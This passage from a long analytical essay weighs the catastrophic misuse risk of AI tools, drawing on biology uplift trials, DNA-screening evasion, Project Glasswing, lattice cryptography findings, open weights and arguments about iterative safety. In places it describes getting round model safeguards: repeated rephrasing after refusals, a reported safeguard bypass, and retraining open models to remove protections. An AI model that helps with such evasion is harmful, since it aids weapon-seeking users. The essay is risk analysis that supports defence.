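If Nielsen is right, keeping an AI as a tool addresses only part of the danger. But his argument assumes an AI that can act in the physical world, so it applies less strongly to a system that only produces designs. It also assumes that a recipe for ruin exists, and he offers candidates and analogies but no example.

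In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted the common claim that technology is letting ever smaller groups do more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing it for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by how lethal they are per dollar and found an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon about equal. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

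Hanson's point is good evidence against a steady rise in danger up to 2018, but weaker evidence against a single discovery that breaks the trend. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who had taught physics and chemistry, and who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Still, there is no known case of a recipe for ruin yet, so anyone who expects one is reasoning from what might be possible.

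### Materials, skill and secrecy

A commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* objected that the story treats the design as the only obstacle. A truck driver had worked out the design of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources as a hobby, yet nobody was setting off home-made nuclear bombs. The commenter argued that AI can't teach people to obtain the materials or hide their work, and that using large amounts of electricity would attract investigators.

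Others pointed out that the truck driver had built only a replica, without a nuclear core. One added that a person who already had the right uranium would need little more than a machine shop to make a crude bomb. The difficult part is enriching the uranium, which has always been slow, expensive and hard to hide, although there might be tricks that are not widely known. Nielsen reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said in a published interview that there was a very simple way to make a bomb. At least two people then developed plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because nobody could get the material.

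The objection is right for known types of nuclear weapon. Amateurs have been able to produce plausible designs for decades, but the lack of material has been enough to stop them from building a weapon. The fusion story has no such obstacle because it is written so that millions of households can evidently buy whatever the generator needs. The story is therefore possible, but far less typical of dangerous designs than it first appears.

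The history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, shows how much can go wrong for a group even when it has the materials for an attack. According to Nielsen, the cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific expertise. The historian Charles Townshend wrote that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands. If both figures are roughly right, the attacks killed about 100,000 times fewer people than that quantity of sarin could have.

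An attacker has to overcome all of these obstacles, so the chances of overcoming each one multiply together. Suppose an attacker has to get a design, obtain materials, do the practical work, avoid discovery and deliver the weapon, with a 30% chance at each step. The chance of passing all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If an AI raises the first chance to 90%, the total only triples, to about 0.73%. If the AI made four of the steps certain but left a 1% chance of obtaining the materials, the total would be 1%. An estimate of *d* should therefore focus on the hardest step that the tool doesn't help with.

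### Accidental discovery and deliberate misuse

In Bostrom's typology, easy nukes are dangerous because somebody will use them on purpose. He puts technologies with a hidden risk in a separate category, where people cause the disaster by accident because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the harms. His closest historical example is the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. Scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It reached 15, because more than half of the lithium's energy came from a form of lithium that they had assumed would contribute none. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

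Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had also calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Bostrom remarks that people were lucky the mistake was in the other calculation.

In deliberate misuse, the user wants the hazard, so a warning offers no protection and only confirms that the answer is dangerous. The factor *u* then depends on whether a safeguard such as a refusal blocks the answer, and no longer on whether anyone notices the danger. Random tests are a poor measure of this because a refused user can rephrase the request and try again. If a safeguard stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting an answer. A developer can lower that chance by closing the account after the first few attempts.

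Misuse can also begin with an accident. In the fusion story, someone can build the bomb from the published plans without ever using the tool, so a developer could refuse every request for a weapon and still cause the disaster. Checks on innocent requests therefore matter even for a developer whose main worry is terrorism.

Karnofsky worried more about a tool's users than about the tool itself. In the phone call that began his 2011 exchange with Tallinn, he said there was a good chance that some human, working with a computer, would gain control of a "super-powerful technology" and make worries about independent AI irrelevant. Tallinn later agreed that this could happen, but he thought that such a person might also destroy the world by accident, through a bug or an ambiguous question.

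Safeguards are weak on models that anyone can download. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained one for only a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful with pandemic agents. Companies that keep control of their models can do more, but they have to decide how many legitimate users to turn away. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut an earlier Fable model's biology blocks by about 85% because so many were false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

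### What AI adds for a novice

Biology is the best field for testing these obstacles because companies and researchers have run controlled trials there. The trials measure uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI tool than with other means, usually an internet search.

Language models help novices a great deal with written and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of difficult problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. People with access to several leading models of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) as people who had only the internet. Almost 90% said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

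The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. That result deserves some caution because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the tools. None of the tasks involved hands-on laboratory work.

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial that did, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.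 The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Before the trial, there was good reason to expect the AI group to do better, because OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

| Measure | AI group compared with internet group | 95% interval |
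|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on written and computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 times | 2.63–6.87 |
| Completing all three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 times | 0.24–2.62 |
| Completing a typical laboratory task, estimated by pooling the results (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 times | 0.74–2.62 |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They did find signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. The pooled estimate gives an 86% chance that AI helped at least somewhat with a typical task, but the researchers devised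 that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Modest help at every step of a project could have a large combined effect. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing them all would rise almost sixfold. The trial doesn't show whether this happens, because its participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, build anything in secret or avoid the police, so the trial tested skill without most of the obstacles that the commenter on the fusion story had in mind.

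### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Many people attributed the result to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. Participants' answers fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those who had AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), found that many of the failures on one task came from approaches that could not have worked. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks with researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a think tank. Only 29 people had ended up with a workable approach, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, which implied a success rate about half as high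 and made clumsy laboratory work seem to be the main problem.

The AI models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had received sound advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It also comes from old transcripts, and nobody has published a trial of the same size with newer models.

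Jia, Bostock and Mak had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that inexperience offers little protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They drew on SecureBio scientists' roughly 60 combined years of laboratory work. The Active Site trial gives this view some support. Its designers expected beginners to struggle to grow cells, since people usually learn this from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. The very low completion rate for the core tasks is evidence against the view. Basic skills seem easier to learn than experts assumed, but completing a long series of steps remains difficult.

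Before the trial's results appeared, Brent and McKelvey (2025) had concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that the obstacle was already gone. They used examples of models' answers to argue that the models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Such examples can show that a model gives useful guidance, but only a comparison with people who lack the model can show how much it changes what users achieve.

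### People who already have training

People with scientific training may need less help than novices to reach a dangerous level of ability, so the risk they pose matters too. In 2024, OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about creating biological threats, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

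Later models did better. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's trials, models notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But these trials were small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1 for their written plans, while those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

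These trials assess written plans, and a company that tests its own model chooses the task and the marking scheme. No public trial appears to have tested whether AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because they can spot bad advice and already have many of the practical skills that the novices lacked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 distinguishes known weapons from new ones. The company judged in September that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The second judgement matters more for the question of recipes for ruin, because known weapons have existed for decades without ending civilisation, and a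 black ball would have to be something new.

Old tests may no longer show when a model crosses that line. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology questions have stopped being informative, and that recent gains have come mainly on the difficult tasks researchers think are most relevant to real risks.

### Molecules, proteins and viruses designed by AI

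Tool AI also includes specialised systems that design molecules, proteins and whole genomes. Their output is closer to the garage generator than a chatbot's is, because it can be something nobody has made before.

An early warning came in 2022, when researchers at a small American drug company ran a thought experiment. Their software usually avoided toxic molecules, and they had it look for them instead. Within six hours it proposed about 40,000 that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. This showed how easily a helpful search can be turned into a harmful one. But the researchers made none of the molecules, so the experiment didn't test how many would work or whether anyone could obtain the ingredients.

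Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for dangerous sequences. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that this software could be evaded. The team used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and the software failed to detect many of them reliably. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The team made this comparison entirely on computers, so it did not establish how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful. Even so, AI had weakened one of the few obstacles that don't depend on an attacker's ignorance, and defenders found the weakness before any known attack.

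The most striking AI designs so far are whole viruses. McPhillips (2026), in *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings*, reported that scientists used an AI program to create viral genomes unlike those of any known natural virus. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, according to Igiogbe (2026) in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* Researchers at the Arc Institute used a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, much as a language model is trained on text. They built the most promising genomes and got new viruses that multiplied.

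How new the viruses were is disputed. The researchers had based their designs on a virus that biologists have studied for ninety years. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the result to training a model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line and then announcing that it can write poetry. On this view, the model mostly reworked its training data. The experiment also had no comparison group, and experts did the laboratory work, so it doesn't show how much the model would help anyone else. It does show that an AI can produce a complete, working genome, which is still far from designing a human virus but closer than AI was a few years ago.

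The gap between chatbots and specialised systems is also shrinking. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can carry out the first steps of using such systems, which could let people with less expertise use them. Researchers still need to test whether the agents can produce good designs this way.

### Which obstacles remain, and in which fields

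AI has clearly lowered the knowledge barrier. A novice with a 2025 model could answer questions that used to require years of training, and newer models give better advice. By mid-2025, AI had lowered the practical skill barrier only slightly. The transcripts suggest that the effect is larger now, but we can only guess its size until somebody repeats the trial.

The trials did not test whether AI helps people obtain materials, keep the work secret or deliver a weapon. AI might help a person plan each of these steps, but it can't supply a substance that governments control or make a supplier ignore a suspicious order. If these steps are the hardest, the large uplift on written questions would lead to a much smaller rise in *d*. The obstacles also depend partly on policy, since a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders removes one of them for everybody.

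Results from biology would exaggerate the danger of AI advice on nuclear weapons, because the nuclear material is so hard to make that better advice about everything else changes little. In cyberattacks, by contrast, the answer can be the weapon, and the attacker needs no laboratory. Partly for this reason, Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks cyberattacks and biological weapons as the most pressing near-term dangers, although the ranking rests on initial judgement, not measurements.

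The garage generator is harder to classify. Anyone could get what they need, as with a computer attack, but the damage would be comparable to a nuclear weapon's. Trials with known viruses can't show whether such a technology exists. Trials can measure how much AI helps people reach a goal that experts already understand, but the obstacles to using an undiscovered technology depend on what it turns out to be made of.

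## Whether the harm can be contained after the danger is known

When somebody uses a dangerous answer to cause damage, the average loss *L* depends on how well other people can limit the harm. Even if sharing information is irreversible, as Wentworth treated it in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, people can sometimes block the use of dangerous knowledge or repair the damage.

### Knowledge, use and damage

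Installing a patch protects users from a known software flaw. Users attacked before then can often restore their files from backups, but they can't take back stolen data.

A broken encryption method is harder to contain. A patch can't fix the underlying mathematics, so every organisation that uses the method has to replace it in its software and devices. The replacement protects only later messages, because anyone who recorded earlier ones can read them once they can break the old method.

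The difficulty of doing the laboratory work and getting the materials for a pathogen may block many attempts to produce one. After a release, isolation and vaccines can slow the spread but not reverse deaths. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

| | Can people withdraw the knowledge once it is public? | Can they block its use? | Can they repair the damage? | How long does the defence take? |
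|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | No | Yes, with a patch | Often, except for stolen data | Weeks to write a patch, longer for everyone to install it |
| Broken encryption method | No | Yes, for new messages | Not for messages already recorded | Usually years |
| Pathogen | No | Partly | Not for deaths | Months to a year or more for a vaccine |
| Garage fusion bomb | No | Only by controlling a part or material it needs | Not for deaths | Unknown |

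Containment is therefore partly a race. If both times start on the day defenders learn of a danger:

**days exposed = days until the defence is in place − days until attackers can use the danger**

A patch protects users if it reaches them before attackers find the flaw. Suppose a patch reaches most users in 45 days and attackers need 60 days to find the flaw. Most users are then protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 10 days, they can exploit the flaw for 35 days before most users have the patch. If AI also helps defenders get the patch to most users in 20 days, that period falls to 10 days.

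For harm that builds up steadily, shortening the exposure reduces the loss in proportion. It helps less against a weapon that needs only one use. If attackers succeed once a month on average, the chance of at least one success is about 69% in 35 days and still 28% in 10 days.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by launching Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). Its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The project gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so that they could repair important software first.

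Repairing the flaws proved harder than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Software developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so many of these patches weren't yet due.

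Outsiders disagreed about how much the model had changed. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separated finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. It combined about 15 tests that mostly measured exploit building and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

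The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Discoveries rose sharply when Glasswing began, but so did spending, because the project included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

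The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The number of repairs is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November but marked only 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

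VulnCheck, a security company, called this a staggering failure, but the ledger appears to cover Anthropic's scans of open-source software and not the repairs that partners made to their own code. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox by May. Even so, the slow progress in fixing open-source software is a serious problem, because so many other products depend on it.

VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. The head start may have worked, the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or attackers may have had easier ways in. The count fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence that restricting the model prevented a disaster.

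In both Glasswing and the fusion story, the helpful use is close to the harmful one. A person who asks a model to find and fix the flaws in a program receives much of what an attacker needs. But in Glasswing's case, the developer recognised the danger before release, and defenders could remove each flaw separately. The fusion generator can't be patched this way, because the design that makes it useful is also the design for a bomb.

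### The lattice results

The next test involved knowledge whose danger no patch can remove. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems on these grids, such as finding the point nearest to a given position, seem to be hard even for a quantum computer.

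On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice results that an internal Claude model had found. Anthropic had shared them two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day, so readers learned of the attack and its limits together.

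The main result is a quantum attack on some structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption more efficient but also give attackers something to exploit. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For example, when *n* is 1,024, an exponential attack that takes 2^n steps needs 2^1,024 of them, while a quasi-polynomial attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs 2^100. Doubling *n* multiplies the steps in the exponential attack by 2^1,024, but those in the quasi-polynomial attack by only about two million. Making the keys longer would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

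The actual algorithm has so much overhead that this advantage doesn't matter at the sizes people use. It needs vastly more computation to break ML-KEM and ML-DSA than older attacks do, and those were already far beyond practical reach. CIRG expected the attack to improve soon, but did not know whether the improvements would make the standards any easier to break. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards at their highest practical security level, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that people can replace a method quickly. On 3 December, the agency said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in its standards.

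The published results differ from the fusion story in most ways. The researchers were studying security, specialists recognised the danger before publication, and nobody can use the attack yet. Other results in the same papers strengthened the case for encryption based on unstructured lattices, which people could switch to if the attack improves.

### Weaknesses that remain secret

A separate set of discoveries worried governments more. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They had reported these to the US government without publishing the details. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record had already reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption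 threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency considered these discoveries separate from the lattice papers.

Defenders are now trying to finish the long move to the new standards early. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reported that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies had joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast transition. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027.

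The secret has to last until enough organisations have made the change. As Anthropic acknowledged, American companies aren't the only ones doing this research, so somebody else may find the same weaknesses. Like Szilard, governments also can't ask for such a change without hinting at the reason, and a rival who knows that a weakness exists has more reason to look for it.

Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to the fusion story. The discovery could affect nearly everyone, and nobody can withdraw it after publication or protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. But people found the weaknesses by looking for them and kept them private, and a replacement already existed. Wentworth's user posted the plans without first looking for dangers, and had no safer design ready.

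### More attacks of a familiar kind

Meanwhile, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen but were not novel. Automated tools and cheap open models can make familiar attacks faster and easier to repeat.

These attacks are mostly ordinary failures in large numbers. Because the methods are familiar, defenders usually know how to block them and can repair part of the damage. The attacks resemble the fusion story only in how widely the ability to carry them out has spread. But they also show that a defence can exist without protecting people, since an organisation that never installs its patches stays vulnerable indefinitely.

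### Open weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can still limit its use after release by blocking requests, closing accounts or switching the model off. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It disputed the need for the order, arguing that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

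The shutdown stopped new requests but could not withdraw answers that users already had. In the case of the fusion generator, a shutdown would have helped only before the user posted the plans. It would be more useful against hacking, where attackers may need the model's help with each new target.

A developer loses these controls when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run a private copy and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. If Moonshot had discovered a serious danger before publishing the weights, it could have switched the model off, but afterwards it could only have asked people to delete their copies.

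A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can take precautions that carry over to every copy, such as leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. But someone who has that material could try to retrain the model on it.

Open-weight models limit how long a head start like Glasswing can last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated in October that open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of similar ability would have appeared in October or November. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

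Half a year is enough time to write and install most patches if developers have the staff, but most organisations need longer to replace their encryption. Publishing a model's weights lets both attackers and defenders act sooner, since the defenders who can use it include volunteers who could not pay for a closed model. For a danger with no defence, such as the garage bomb, publication helps only the attackers.

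### When trial and error fails

Even when people can't contain a disaster, smaller failures might teach them to prevent it. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that humanity would probably survive advanced AI if this process worked, so efforts to prevent extinction should concentrate on cases where it fails.

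One cause of breakdown is rewarding people for hiding problems. Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and who soon has programs that fail silently. He thought training AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it corrects mistakes that raters notice and favours those they overlook.

Another cause is not knowing what to look for. The fusion generator, for example, passes every test its builder thinks of. To show why advice from an AI might not help, Wentworth described a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another says the mixing is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and to test the claim he would have to mix explosives at home.

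Feedback can also arrive too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test could not reveal what decades of exhaust fumes would do to people's brains. Wentworth used this as a historical parallel to the generator, but it also shows that people may not learn enough from an early, small failure. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors soon warned about the fumes. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales in May 1925 but resumed them in 1926, after a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no grounds for a ban.

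The last cause in Wentworth's list, which he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that trial and error improves only what people measure. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but nobody can quickly test whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants.

Wentworth's argument helps identify where a catastrophe could happen, but not how likely one is. Wentworth also treats trial and error as either working or failing, although feedback can be more or less prompt and clear. Researchers can sometimes build a small, safe version of a problem they can't test directly, as Sun and colleagues did when they checked whether coding agents would mention security flaws in their own work. Developers can use such tests to improve a tool's warnings before anyone asks it to design a reactor, although a model that learns to mention memory errors might still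 overlook that a reactor design could be used to build a bomb.

### The doomed rock climber

If small failures teach useful lessons, preventing them could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argued in *AI Safety* that safety measures may make AI more dangerous by postponing the first failure. They compared this to giving chalk to a climber who is certain to fall. The chalk would help her climb higher but could not prevent the fall, so giving it to her at 4 feet may mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

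Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If people provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

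Together, these claims imply that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle for anyone who wants to reject the conclusion. They say the argument does not apply to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

A simple model shows how the argument works. Let *λ* be the expected number of failures a year, and let the harm from a failure start at 1 and grow at a continuous rate *g*. Over *T* years:

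**expected harm of the first failure = ∫₀ᵀ λe^(−λt) × e^(gt) dt**

In the formula, λe^(−λt) gives the chance that the first failure comes at about time *t*, and e^(gt) is the harm it would then cause. The table uses *g* = 0.2 and *T* = 10, so a failure would do about seven times as much harm at the end of the period as at the start. The last column adds up the harm from all failures, assuming they continue at the same rate and nobody learns from them.

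| Expected failures a year | Expected harm of the first failure | Expected harm of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 31.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.73 | 12.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.72 | 3.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.6 |

The middle column partly supports Cappelen and colleagues. Moderate safety measures, which cut the rate from 1 to 0.2, raise the expected harm of the first failure. Very good measures lower it, because they will probably prevent any failure in the ten years. This benefit depends on the danger ending after that period, for instance because people adopt a safer kind of system. If failure is certain eventually, as the first premise says, better safety measures only delay the first failure and make it worse.

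Optimists therefore reject the first premise. They expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows, as falling accident rates in aviation might suggest. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety requires a precision that destruction doesn't. They compare making systems safe to playing darts, where hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will become perfect, but they don't show that a failure killing 10,000 people is certain.

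The last column of the table suggests a better reply, that people should care about the total harm and not only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and someone can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack worse, since the town is larger, but fewer people die overall. They answer that if the village were destroyed, the town might protect itself.

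That answer is reasonable, but it makes their conclusion depend on people learning from early failures. If people learn nothing and development continues, letting a small disaster happen only adds to the deaths. To justify leaving out a safety measure, somebody would have to show that people would learn more from the disaster it prevents than they could from investigations, near misses and deliberate tests.

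Containment also weakens the link between a system's power and the harm its failure causes. In their analogy of a climber on a cliff, Cappelen and colleagues concede that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, since the climber can use them to climb and grab them if she falls. They doubt that similar safeguards for AI could prevent a final catastrophe, because the same fallible people would operate them and some damage is permanent. For less extreme failures, switching off a hosted model or quickly replacing an encryption method can limit the harm. Publishing a model's weights removes the first option but not the second.

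## The everyday failures of AI tools and how much harm they do

The failures people encounter in AI tools are much smaller than the disasters Cappelen and colleagues discussed. A chatbot gives bad medical advice or invents a court case, a coding assistant writes an insecure program, or a lonely person comes to depend on a chatbot for company. If failures like these account for most of the expected harm, the answer to the 2020 question is fairly reassuring.

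### The case for ordinary failures

The best-known argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool and that its effects on society will take decades to arrive. They still consider AI important, putting it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

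Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that adoption is slow. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but companies then have to build products with it and people have to change how they work. This takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. To show why, they describe the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on information that would come too late to be useful.

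They also expect people to keep control without approving every step. Auditors can test a system before release, monitoring can alert a person when something unusual happens, and automatic cut-offs can stop the system. Companies that neglect safety tend to do badly. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

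For the failures that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. In the formula for expected harm, slow adoption keeps *N* low where mistakes are dangerous, human control lowers *u* and *d*, and resilience lowers *L*.

They discuss the comparison with nuclear weapons but, leaving military AI aside, consider nuclear power the better analogy for accidents. A reactor accident harms the people nearby, which gives their government a reason to insist on safety. Countries also never raced to build unsafe reactors as they raced to build bombs. Wentworth's garage generator doesn't fit this analogy, because anyone can turn it into a bomb.

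Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is also a limited guide to expected harm, because it describes what they see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities for others. The median harm can be low even when the expected harm is high, because the median leaves out the rare disasters that may account for most of the expected harm.

### The critics, and what the authors now say

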